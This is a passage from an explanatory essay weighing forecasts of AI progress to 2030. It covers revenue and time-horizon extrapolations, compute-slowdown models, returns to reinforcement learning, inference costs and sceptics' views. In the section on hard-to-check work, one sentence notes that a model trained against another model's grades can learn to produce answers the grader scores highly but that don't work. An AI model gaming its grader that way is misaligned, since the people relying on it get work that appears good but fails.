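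Todd expects at least one more driver of AI progress to emerge by 2030. When gains from pretraining seemed to be slowing in 2024, reasoning models took over. He attributes this to researchers looking for a new technique when the current one stops producing gains, rather than to luck. His forecast depends on compute and research talent continuing to grow, and he expects both to run into limits some time after 2028.

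### Ten trillion dollars and month-long tasks

Todd then extrapolates from the revenue of companies selling the most advanced AI models. According to 80,000 Hours, these companies are earning revenue at a rate of about $100 billion a year. Their revenue grew 3x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and at an annual rate of 5.5x in the first nine months of 2026. Todd thinks that systems earning $10 trillion a year would be close to AGI, in the sense of AI that can do most remote work. Revenue would reach that level in 4.2 years if it grew 3x a year, or 2.7 years if it grew 5.5x. He calls the $10 trillion figure an order-of-magnitude guess. One trillion dollars seems too little for such systems, and $100 trillion would be nearly the whole output of the world economy.

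This extrapolation assumes that customers will keep at least tripling their spending each year. They are unlikely to do so unless AI takes over much of today's office work, so the extrapolation assumes the gain in capability it is supposed to predict. Todd accepts that revenue growth would slow if capabilities stopped advancing. Revenue is useful evidence of past progress because developers can't raise it by training models on test questions, but it is a much weaker guide to 2030. Sevilla and Edelman, who also extend trends, considered tripling very hard to maintain and yearly doubling until 2030 more realistic. Doubling from today's $100 billion would give $1.6 trillion after four years, less than a sixth of Todd's figure.

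His other extrapolation uses METR's 80% time horizon, which was about three hours in September 2026. A work-month of 167 hours is 56 times as long, or 5.8 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, as it has since 2024, models will reach month-long tasks in about August 2028. At the earlier rate of one doubling every seven months, they would do so in early 2030. Todd uses the faster rate and expects models to reach multi-year tasks one or two years after month-long ones.

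This forecast assumes that the four-month doubling time will last and that a month-long task on METR's scale resembles a month of ordinary work. Todd says that a model with a month-long horizon "may well be close" to a human machine learning engineer in productivity. However, the blogger joelbkr points out in *Straight lines on graphs* that test designers need tasks they can mark cheaply and automatically. As tasks get longer, the ones that qualify may represent a shrinking part of real work. Some of the harder tasks in METR's older suite also let the model check its score without limit, which few jobs allow. And there were only about 20 effective data points, too few to reliably distinguish a change in the trend from chance.

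*Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a web page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the more general objection that a steady trend in a measurement doesn't show what future models will be able to do. For example, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, may fall along a perfectly straight line, but nobody could have worked out in advance how well a model with a given perplexity would play chess. The time horizon is easier to interpret, but it doesn't show which jobs a model can do either. Todd himself notes that if coding is half of a software engineer's work, making coding ten times faster only roughly doubles the engineer's output.

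Todd doesn't treat either extrapolation as certain. He puts the chance that AI has transformative effects within the next few years at very roughly 40%, and says his estimates can easily change by 25 percentage points from one day to the next.

### Trusting a trend without knowing its cause

Todd cannot say what the next driver will be, but he expects one because earlier ones appeared in time to keep the trend going. Others go further and argue that a trend that has survived many predicted obstacles deserves trust even if nobody can say what will sustain it. The essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* defends this with the example of a geyser. A visitor who knows only how long ago it last erupted should use that length of time as a median guess for the wait until the next eruption. Similarly, a trend that nobody understands at all should have an even chance of lasting as long again as it has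 lasted so far.

A short calculation gives the same result. If the observer is equally likely to arrive at any point in the trend's life, a trend of age T has a T/(T + s) chance of lasting at least s more years, which is one half when s equals T. The essay dates AI's dramatic improvement from GPT-1, which it places in 2017. That makes the trend nine years old, with a 64% chance (9/14) of lasting at least another five years.

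But the answer depends on what counts as the trend. The rapid growth of training compute began around 2010, and by the same formula it has a 76% chance of continuing for five more years. The four-month doubling of the time horizon began in 2024, less than three years ago, so its chance is below 38%. The rule therefore supports the claim that AI will keep improving much more strongly than the claim that it will improve at the rate of the past two years.

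The rule also ignores everything people know about the causes, and its defenders think this is often an advantage, because forecasters can foresee obstacles but not the solutions that somebody will find. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites solar power forecasts that predicted a levelling-off year after year while installations kept growing. It also describes a team from the Wharton business school that fitted curves to METR's data in early 2026 and expected the time horizon to flatten, but the next model rose above their curve. Such examples show that predicted ceilings are often wrong, but not how often, because people remember the trends that survived and forget the many that didn't.

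Steady trends are most trustworthy when many independent causes contribute to them. If ten unrelated improvements each supply a tenth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, losing one leaves 90% of the growth, and a replacement has time to appear. A trend that depends on a single input can look just as steady until the input reaches its limit. For example, the number of people infected in an epidemic may double every week for months, but it has to stop growing when few people are left to infect. The early data don't show when this will happen, so a forecaster also has to know the size of the population.

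AI progress seems to belong in the first group if one counts techniques. Pretraining, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and scaffolding are four ways to improve a model, and developers have already shifted from one to another when returns fell. But the first three need large amounts of compute, as do experiments with new techniques, and every shift so far happened while compute was growing rapidly. The record is therefore good evidence that researchers can replace a fading technique, but it provides almost no evidence about what happens when compute grows more slowly. The argument is fairly strong for the next two years, because developers have already ordered or begun to build much of the hardware for that period, and weaker for 2029 to 2031.

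Some of the inputs also have calculable limits. If AI revenue did reach $10 trillion by 2030 and kept tripling each year, it would exceed the current output of the world economy within about three years. Training compute would reach its limit sooner, because a single run can use only a limited share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the largest training runs used about 2.5% of the installed capacity of leading AI chips while they ran, and expected that capacity to grow 2.3x a year, or about 64-fold in five years. A run that was 1,000 times larger but took no longer would need about 39% of all capacity in 2030. From there, using a larger share could increase training compute by at most another factor of 2.6.

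## The view that progress will slow when computing power grows more slowly

Many people who accept the trends of the past five years still expect progress to slow around 2030. They think compute drove most of the progress, by allowing larger training runs and letting researchers test more ideas, and that compute can't keep growing four- or fivefold a year. The size of the slowdown would depend on how closely capability follows compute and how sharply compute growth drops.

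### From slower compute to a slower time horizon

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a few equations to work out how closely METR's time horizon should follow compute. They start from the fact that, in the years up to 2025, the 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months and research compute also grew at a steady exponential rate. They check OpenAI's compute growth by converting its spending on training and experiments since 2018 into FLOP.

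Their horizon equation makes the time horizon depend on effective compute:

H = f(A × T)

Here H is the time horizon, T is training compute, A is algorithmic efficiency, and f can be any smooth function. If effective compute rises by 1%, the horizon rises by ε%, where ε is the elasticity of the horizon with respect to effective compute. It follows that:

growth of H = ε × (growth of T + growth of A)

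"Growth" here means growth on a logarithmic scale. If something quadruples every year and its growth halves, it then doubles every year.

Their research equation, which comes from the economics of innovation, describes how fast methods improve:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas become harder to find more quickly as methods improve. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ / A^β. If methods improve faster than the growth in experiments can support, A^β outgrows E^λ and the improvement slows. If they improve more slowly than that, the improvement speeds up. The rate settles where the two sides balance:

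growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

If training and experiments keep constant shares of research compute, both grow as fast as the total. The equations then combine into one:

growth of H = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

Because the horizon and research compute both grew at constant rates up to 2025, ε must have been constant too. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the horizon. Slower growth in compute slows progress both because training runs grow more slowly and because researchers have less compute for finding better methods.

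Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.454 and cite an estimate of about 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, if research compute grows fourfold a year, the horizon grows about 3.4-fold a year. It therefore doubles every 6.8 months, close to the seven months METR measured. About half of the growth comes directly from training compute and the rest from better methods.

In Todd's extrapolation, AI can complete month-long tasks with 80% success in August 2028, after 5.8 doublings of four months each. If the growth of compute halved in September 2026, each doubling would take eight months, and AI would reach that level in July 2030, after 46 months instead of 23.

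However, two quantities can both grow exponentially for years without one causing the other. The conclusion that slower growth in compute must slow the horizon's growth is only as reliable as the equations it comes from.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

Whitfill and colleagues tested the horizon equation on two families of AI models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within each family differ in size but share the same training methods, so they have the same A. If the equation is right and ε is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute, with the same slope in both families. The researchers measured the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

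Whitfill and colleagues had 30 data points. After they gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained most of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906, where 1 would be a perfect fit). The largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all three sizes of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger models had less text per parameter. Adjusting for this raised R² to 0.949.

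The result supports a roughly constant ε over about four orders of magnitude of compute. But it comes from only two families, and it doesn't test the research equation, which accounts for about half of the predicted slowdown. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive either. A slightly curved line fits the points better (R² = 0.972). If the relationship is curved, each further increase in compute lengthens the horizon by less than the one before, and their forecast delay for week-long tasks grows from two years to seven.

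### Forecasts based on OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues turned the equations into dates using OpenAI's projections of its compute spending up to 2030, which the news site *The Information* reported in September 2025. Under these projections, compute grows at about its past rate until around 2028 and more slowly after that. Models would then reach 50% success on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the old trend. They would reach 80% success on those tasks seven years later than on the old trend.

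The delay is longer at an 80% success rate because models reach any given task length later, so more of the doublings fall in the slow period. Longer tasks are delayed more for the same reason. Suppose the horizon at 80% success doubles every four months until the end of 2028, and every 14 months after that. Models would still reach month-long tasks in August 2028, with no delay, but they would reach year-long tasks (about 2,000 hours) in autumn 2031 instead of late 2029.

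The dates for 50% success already look too late. By September 2026, the best models' horizon at 50% success had passed 16 hours, at most 3.4 doublings short of a work-month. Even if each doubling took eight months, the horizon would reach a work-month by about the end of 2028. The equations could still be accurate for a slowdown that starts from this higher level. But if the horizon began growing faster after 2024 without a matching change in compute, strict proportionality is also doubtful.

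The spending plan is also out of date. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's compute was growing about 2.2x a year. By November 2026, according to summaries in Epoch AI's *Publications*, OpenAI's compute spending was growing 3x a year and Anthropic's 4x. This makes a slowdown before 2028 less likely, but it doesn't show that either company can sustain that growth into the 2030s.

### What researchers add

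The research equation includes compute but not labour. Whitfill and colleagues chose this partly for simplicity and partly because they find it plausible that compute limits research more than labour does. Without labour in the equation, running more AI researchers doesn't speed up research. They acknowledge that this rules out a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research and speed up their own improvement.

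In an appendix, they add the number of researchers to their equation. They use an estimate that gives labour about two thirds of the weight in OpenAI's research and compute one third, and they note that the company's staff has grown 1.6x a year. Halving the growth of compute then cuts the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because compute has grown much faster than staff and so explains most of the past growth. Hiring is likely to slow along with compute because the same investors pay for both, and that would shrink the difference further.

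By the same numbers, if compute growth fell from 4x a year to 1.5x, research labour would have to grow about 12x a year instead of 1.6x to keep the horizon growing at the old rate. No company can hire that fast, so nearly all the additional work would have to come from AI. This calculation assumes that extra labour stays as useful when each researcher has less compute for experiments, which is one of the main points in dispute about such a feedback loop.

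There is some evidence that AI already helps improve AI models. METR studied Anthropic from August to October 2026. According to a summary by Globaia, it found that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, mostly because of help from AI rather than faster growth in training compute. A forecast that leaves out AI labour therefore probably overstates the slowdown, though how much depends on whether this help keeps growing.

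### Why larger investments take longer

The argument so far assumes, based on one company's plan, that computing power will grow more slowly. In *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI explain why this might happen even if investors remain interested.

Edelman and Ho expect investors to fund perhaps a tenfold increase in compute, wait to see what the resulting products earn, and then decide whether to fund another. Investors who were sure that larger models would pay off could fund a thousandfold increase at once, but they can't be sure, and a mistake on that scale would be ruinous. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, investors and chip manufacturers reacted with disbelief.

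Each of these rounds takes longer than the last. The lead time is the time from planning a project to deploying the model it produces. A developer can rent a few hundred chips within days, but a much larger project first needs new buildings, then new power plants, and eventually new chip factories ("fabs"). Edelman and Ho give these estimates:

| What the developer needs | Investment in compute | Lead time |
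|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about half a year |
| A new data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| A major upgrade of an existing fab | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| A new cutting-edge fab | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Their best guess is that every tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the lead time. On the old trend of 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes about three years. In a simplified version of the argument, the next three tenfold increases take four, five and six years. This puts the developer one year behind the old trend after the first increase, three years after the second, and six after the third.

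OpenAI probably had more than $15 billion worth of compute in September 2025. A simple extrapolation would give it a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but Edelman and Ho expect one around 2035 after they account for growing lead times. Their forecast is for a developer's total stock of compute, but training runs could keep growing 5x a year for another year or two if developers devoted a larger share of that stock to training.

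The table gives typical times, but some projects are much faster. Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus data centre, with more than 100,000 chips, in 122 days. Developers can also apply for permits before they have the money, and a government that treated AI as a wartime project could pay to build everything at once. Better tests of a model's economic value could mean that investors don't have to wait for sales figures. Edelman and Ho concede that the effect might be only half as large as they expect, but they are confident that lead times will grow.

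The predicted slowdown among developers has not yet happened. OpenAI's compute spending was growing faster in late 2026 than when Edelman and Ho wrote. Either its investors have committed to the next step before seeing the full results of the last one, or revenue has grown fast enough to reassure them. A summary in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* also describes financing as unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth in compute. However, most of the spending so far has gone into chips and data centres. The longest lead times in the table are for new fabs, and the argument has hardly been tested for those.

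### Compute growth of about 50% a year

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, makes a simpler argument based on cost. He estimates that the computing power of the largest training systems was on course to grow about 160-fold between 2022 and 2026, or 3.55x a year. Falling prices per calculation accounted for about 1.4x a year, and higher spending for the rest. If costs kept growing at the same pace, a training system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov considers the first figure just about plausible, but the second plausible only if AI becomes far more useful by then.

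When spending stops growing, only the 1.4x from cheaper computing remains. Nesov calculates that training compute could grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until about 2050. The later increase might also improve models less, because developers will have run out of new text. He estimates that the most compute-efficient kind of model trained on a $140 billion system would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer with 100 trillion would have to use each one 14 times, and experiments suggest that repetition loses most of its value after roughly five to 15 times.

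In the discussion below the essay, Nesov and a commenter settled on a milder slowdown, with compute growing about 1.55x a year, a figure they reached in two ways. If investment grows 1.1x a year and performance per dollar 1.4x, compute grows about 1.54x. If chip production grows 1.3x and chip efficiency 1.2x, it grows about 1.56x. The second 2,000-fold increase would then be complete around 2045. Another commenter suspected that even this is too optimistic, because chip sales fund some of the research that improves chips. If sales stopped growing, chips might improve more slowly too.

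80,000 Hours estimates nearly the same rate from the supply of manufacturing equipment. AI chip production has grown faster than total chip production by taking over capacity that used to make other chips, mostly for mobile phones. AI chips now use about half of the most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling, growth would depend on new fabs, which all need lithography machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Even at maximum output, ASML might only be able to support 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. If each chip also improves by 30% a year, total compute would grow by a little over 50% a year.

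These estimates are all close to 1.5x a year, but they don't independently confirm one another, because they all assume that chips will keep improving at about their recent rate. They also depend on how much money AI earns. Nesov's estimate applies only if AI has no transformative commercial success, a condition he doesn't particularly expect to hold. He thought a mildly useful AI product might earn the winning companies about $100 billion a year each. The leading developers together reached that rate in 2026, and their revenue was still multiplying. 80,000 Hours notes that Taiwan's TSMC, which makes the leading AI chips, invested only about $150 billion over five years. An industry with trillions of dollars in revenue could pay for far more chip factories, though building them would still take years.

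According to 80,000 Hours, if compute growth fell to 50% a year, progress that used to take two years would probably take three to five. If the research workforce also stopped growing quickly, it might take five to seven. The equations of Whitfill and colleagues give a similar range. When compute growth falls from 4x a year to 1.5x, two years' progress takes 6.8 years if better methods depend only on compute, and about five if staff also keeps growing 1.6x a year. If algorithmic efficiency kept tripling every year, the same progress would take 3.3 years. Much of the uncertainty about the size of the slowdown therefore comes from not knowing whether better methods need more compute.

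Progress would probably not slow as soon as compute growth does. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that, while compute grows as fast as it has recently, algorithmic progress adjusts to a change with a half-life of only months. In their research equation, however, the adjustment slows as compute growth falls, and at 1.5x a year it would take about 3.4 times as long as at 4x. Developers also need time to learn how to use a new cluster. One commenter on Nesov's essay guessed that if compute growth slowed sharply by 2029, the effect on progress would become obvious only around 2031 or 2032. In that case, progress would stay close to the old trend for most of the next five years, even if the argument about compute is right.

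### Shifts that developers can make only once

Some of the recent growth came from moving existing compute to more productive uses. This can make progress outpace the growth of total compute for a few years, but only until there is no more compute to move. Developers have lengthened their training runs, devoted a larger share of their chips to the biggest run, and taken over a larger share of the world's chip production. They have also switched to less precise numbers, which chips can process faster, but they can't reduce precision much further.

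The largest shift has been towards reinforcement learning, which has taken a growing share of training compute since 2024. Suppose that share rose from 1% to 50% in two years while total training compute grew 5x a year. Compute for reinforcement learning would then have grown 1,250x, or about 35x a year. Once the share is 50%, moving all the remaining training compute to reinforcement learning could only double the amount it gets.

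If the rapid progress since 2024 came mainly from this shift, the four-month doubling time is a poor guide to the next five years, even if total compute keeps growing as before. But the benefits may outlast the shift, because developers can also improve the tasks and methods they use for reinforcement learning.

### Ord's estimate of the returns to reinforcement learning

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025) that the end of this shift matters a great deal, because reinforcement learning makes poor use of additional compute. His main evidence is a pair of charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, showing the model's scores on a mathematics competition called AIME. Using about 100 times as much inference compute raised o1's score from about 20% to 80%, while using about 100 times as much compute for reinforcement learning raised it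 only from about 33% to 66%.

On a logarithmic scale, the line for reinforcement learning is therefore about half as steep. The odds of a right answer give the same result. Going from 20% to 80% multiplies the odds by 16, and going from 33% to 66% multiplies them by about four, so it takes about two of the smaller gains to match the larger one. Ord infers that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. As a check, he looked at the training of OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, where a 10,000-fold increase raised the score on another version of AIME from about 26% to 88%.

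Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times as much pretraining compute. Ord cites estimates that the same gain takes about 1,000 times as much inference compute. If reinforcement learning requires twice as many orders of magnitude as inference, that gain would take a million times as much reinforcement learning compute.

This was affordable at first because reinforcement learning started from almost nothing. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, doing ten times as much adds only 10%. Once it costs as much as pretraining, doing ten times as much makes the whole training run 5.5 times as expensive, and further increases raise the total almost in proportion. xAI indicated that its model Grok 4 had reached this point in July 2025. Ord calculates that another millionfold increase from there would take five years' worth of the world's electricity.

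Ord's critics raise two main objections. One commenter on a forum copy of his essay *How well does RL scale?* (2025) argued that reinforcement learning raises the highest level a model can reach. The commenter said that GPT-5 does far better than GPT-4 when both have plenty of time to think, so extra inference can't simply replace training. Ord replied that reinforcement learning mostly helps by making longer reasoning useful, and that users then have to pay for that reasoning every time. He said his main claim was that growth in compute would help progress less than before, though he also expects progress to slow.

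The other objection is that his numbers are uncertain. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) points out that OpenAI's charts have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis. In a separate, much smaller experiment, a better reinforcement learning algorithm more than doubled the slope, which would be enough to close the gap with inference. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost.

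A commenter on the forum expected reinforcement learning to need 1.5 to two times as many orders of magnitude as pretraining, not three times as many. To match a 100-fold increase in pretraining, a developer would then need 1,000 to 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning instead of a million times as much. At 5x a year, training compute grows 1,000-fold in a little over four years, 10,000-fold in just under six, and a millionfold in more than eight. So the data show that the gains that took little compute, because reinforcement learning started from a tiny base, are ending, but they are too limited to show that reinforcement learning has nearly reached its limit.

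### Whether longer tasks cost too much

If progress depends more on inference, the cost of each use matters more. A developer pays for training once and can spread that cost over millions of users, but every task adds to the cost of inference. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025), Ord suspects that METR's horizons have grown partly because testers have allowed more and more spending on each task.

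He compares AI models by their hourly cost, which is the cost of a task divided by the time a person would need to do it. On a METR chart from 2025, human engineers cost about $120 an hour. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its longest horizon, an hour and a half. Models on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs.

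Ord calls this moderate evidence because the chart covers few models and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may have been too high. He also couldn't use METR's total spending on each model. METR keeps a model running until its performance stops improving, and often for much longer, so the total overstates the cost of achieving the result.

*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, points out that longer tasks should cost more, because they also cost more when people do them. If the cost per task doubles each time the horizon doubles, AI stays as cheap relative to people as before, and the trend can continue. If the cost quadruples instead, a model that starts at a tenth of the human cost becomes as expensive as a person after 3.3 doublings of the horizon, or about 13 months at the recent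 rate. Redwood Research suspects that most of the progress in 2025 was of the sustainable kind, but its charts use invented data to illustrate the difference.

Epoch AI estimates that once a model reaches a new level of capability, the price of that capability also falls quickly, by very roughly 5x to 10x a year. For example, scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and five million in December, at about a third of the cost. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that much of the progress on benchmarks required more expensive models, while the price of any fixed level of performance fell rapidly.

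Falling prices make a capability affordable soon after it first appears, so high costs may delay its use by only a year or two. But the next advance may still be too expensive if it requires much more inference. If each new level requires ten times as much inference and prices fall tenfold a year, users can move up one level a year without paying more. If prices fall only fivefold a year, users have to pay twice as much for each new level or wait about five months longer. Ord doubts that most consumers would pay more than about ten times what they pay now. Companies might, because a model that can finish a month-long project is worth far more to them than one that can finish an hour's work.

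## The view that current methods will stall without a breakthrough

Some researchers think progress would falter even if developers had plenty of money, chips and research staff, because current methods can't give a model some of the abilities that human work requires. On this view, k in the equation that ties capability to the logarithm of compute (the gain from a given proportional increase in compute) is close to zero for those abilities, however large it is for mathematics or code. A developer who used ten times as much compute would get a model that is better at what models already do well but hardly better at anything else.

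This claim is narrower than the claim that AI will stop improving. Scores on tests of mathematics and code could rise for years while the missing abilities keep AI out of most jobs. How much that would matter depends on which abilities are missing, and the sceptics disagree about which ones are.

### What the sceptics think is missing

Yann LeCun, who won a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks language models lack an understanding of the physical world. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end and left Meta to build an alternative at his own company, AMI Labs. In Seoul in October 2026, he said the next breakthrough would come from systems that understand and predict physical events. He granted that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where one step follows predictably from another, according to IT之家's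 *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026). But most information in the real world is far less predictable than language. A teenager learns to drive with a few hours of practice, yet nobody has built a car that drives itself in all conditions, or a robot that can do a new task without training.

CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI”* sets out the calculation LeCun uses to support this. A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or 60 to 90 terabytes, which he rounds up to 100. A child is awake for about 16,000 hours in the first four years of life, and the optic nerve carries about two megabytes a second to the brain, for a total of 115 terabytes. So a four-year-old has taken in about as much raw data through sight, without reading, as the largest models have from text.

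The calculation compares bytes, however, and much of what a child sees each second repeats the second before. It shows that text isn't the only rich source of data, but doesn't show that text is insufficient. LeCun's alternative is also unfinished. He wants "world models", which learn physical regularities and causes and use them to predict the results of actions. A commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* explains that video is harder to predict than text because a language model picks each token from a list of perhaps 65,000, while a single frame of video has vastly more possible values. LeCun thinks people and animals avoid this problem by predicting a summary of what will happen instead of every detail, but it is unclear how a machine could learn to do so efficiently.

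The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks current models lack the ability to learn on the job. Developers normally fix a model's parameters before they release it, so after six months of work for a company it can still draw only on its training and whatever notes it can read, while a human employee gets better every week. As 80,000 Hours summarises his argument, AI won't learn most jobs until it can learn continually and from far fewer examples, and both will take a larger breakthrough. He still expects AGI "in the next decade or two", according to 2ooks' *AI Scaling Limits and the Research Paradigm*, a page of personal notes on his December 2025 essay. He also expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as happened with in-context learning (a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its instructions). Todd replies that more pretraining and longer context windows, which let a model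 read more text at once, might get close enough to continual learning.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, is less specific about what is missing. According to 2ooks, he said in a late-2025 interview with Patel that 100 times more compute would make some difference but not transform what models can do. He thinks the field needs new ideas more than scale. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has long argued that neural networks generalise unreliably beyond their training data and need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols.

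LeCun and Sutskever both lead companies that are betting on other methods, so they have the same kind of commercial interest in their forecasts as the chief executives who predict that current methods will be enough.

The latest report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) forecasts a change in methods, though news coverage has placed the study on the sceptical side. Every five years the study asks a panel of experts to assess the field, and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford chaired the panel for this third report, published in November 2026. The headline *Stanford’s 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road* (Constantin, 2026) goes further than the panel did. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists all 12 of the panel's takeaways. The first is that scaling is running into limits on data and compute,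 "shifting the frontier toward reasoning and inference-time compute". That shift has been under way since 2024. The panel also expects smarter algorithms and smaller models to matter more (Constantin, 2026). Its last takeaway is that if the current pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

### Training on answers that can be checked quickly

The best argument for a stall is based on how reinforcement learning works, not on a theory of intelligence. Todd, who expects rapid progress, considers it the strongest case against his own view.

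Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt and at least an occasional success to reinforce. When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can check each attempt in a fraction of a second, so a developer can run millions of attempts and adjust the model after each batch. The results of a business strategy may take a year to appear and may depend as much on luck as on the strategy. If results take six months, a developer can learn from at most ten successive rounds in five years, however many attempts run in parallel. Pretraining doesn't solve this problem either, because the available text contains few records of how people do such work.

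Todd therefore grants that AI may become superhuman at well-defined tasks but stay poor at work that is loosely defined, takes months, or depends on a lot of context. Most office jobs include a lot of this work. A software engineer, for example, has to find out what to build, agree on it with other people, and understand a huge existing codebase.

On this argument, the limit on methods could eventually cause a shortage of money that stalls progress even on the tasks AI does well. Once AI had taken over the checkable work people do on computers, revenue would stop growing. Freely available models would catch up with the best ones and push prices down, and investors would have less reason to pay for larger training runs. Constantin reports that the AI100 panel finds no sign of AI's economic impact in macroeconomic data or in companies' returns, and concludes that AI "is not yet paying its way".

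Some people also doubt that this kind of training creates abilities at all, even in mathematics. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025) collects evidence that it mostly draws out what a model can already do. A Tsinghua University team compared models before and after reinforcement learning, counting a problem as solved if at least one of a model's attempts succeeded. The trained models did better when allowed only a few attempts per problem, but the original models caught up at between eight and 400 attempts, depending on the test, and then overtook them.

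To see how this can happen, suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a set on any given attempt. Reinforcement learning then turns it into a model that always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60% and the original model 2%. With 400 attempts, the trained model still solves 60%, while the original model solves practically all of them (1 − 0.98^400 > 99.9%). Training has made the model far more useful, since people can rarely pick out a right answer from 400 attempts, but it has narrowed the range of problems the model can solve.

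In the Tsinghua experiments, the point at which the model without reinforcement learning caught up hardly moved when the team changed the algorithm, and it came slightly earlier after more training. If that holds in general, reinforcement learning can only bring a model closer to a ceiling set by the pretrained model's abilities. Nesov also cites an experiment in which training on a thousand worked solutions brought ordinary models roughly level with models trained by reinforcement learning. That would be surprising if reinforcement learning had taught those models much that was new.

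These experiments used at most 450 training steps, and Nesov thought that much more compute might begin to create abilities. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, without learning from human games. A low ceiling is hard to believe after the results of 2026, when AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. It is implausible that the pretrained models of 2024 would have solved them in a few hundred attempts. But pretrained models have improved too, and even o1 and o3 probably started from different ones, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Nesov expected the question to be mostly settled by 2028. If there is a ceiling and only pretraining raises it, continued progress depends on pretraining, which developers have recently expanded more slowly than reinforcement learning.

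### Evidence from work that is hard to check

Training on checkable problems could still help with other work in two ways. A model may learn general habits, such as testing a hypothesis or going back after a mistake, which would explain why o1 also improved at legal reasoning. Developers can also have one model grade another's answers, because recognising a good strategy is easier than inventing one. The second method is limited by the quality of the grader, since a model can learn to produce answers that the grader scores highly but that don't work.

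In his 80,000 Hours article, Todd lists several signs that progress does carry over. METR found that models improved at similar rates on the messier and less messy tasks in its suite. Scores have risen quickly on GDPval, a benchmark of realistic office tasks. In a *New York Times* test in March 2026, most people preferred AI writing to passages by Cormac McCarthy and Ursula K. Le Guin. Ken Griffin, who runs one of the world's largest hedge funds, said in January 2026 that AI's work looked insightful for a few sentences but was garbage after that. By May, he was saying that AI agents did in hours or days what people with master's degrees and doctorates in finance used to do in weeks or months.

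Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others. METR still had to choose messier tasks that it could mark automatically. The writing test compared short-term preferences, which developers can collect by the million and train on. It therefore shows that AI can do work that a program can't check, as long as people can judge it quickly, but it doesn't show that AI can do work whose quality only becomes clear much later. Griffin's account is about such work, but it is one customer's impression.

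Stanford's AI Index for 2026, a yearly survey of the field, found productivity gains of 14% to 26% in customer support and software development, but weaker or even negative effects on tasks that need more judgment, according to The Decoder's *Stanford's AI Index 2026 shows rapid progress, growing safety concerns* (2026). On METR's new tasks of November 2026, models also did worse where the work required judgment. METR's evidence is stronger because it comes from recent models. Productivity studies take time, so those in the AI Index, which came out in spring 2026, mostly describe older models.

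The Index also contains results that don't fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable work. The largest productivity gain, up to 72%, was in marketing teams, although advertisements have no correct answer to check against. Computer Weekly's *Habilidades da IA aceleram, mais a confiança do público cai* (2026) reports that a leading model that performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time, against 90.1% for people. A program can easily check clock readings, so a lack of checkable answers can't explain this failure. Either developers had not trained the model for the task, or it was poor at interpreting images. The second explanation fits LeCun's account better. The same survey found AI weak at learning from video, planning in many steps and doing household chores.

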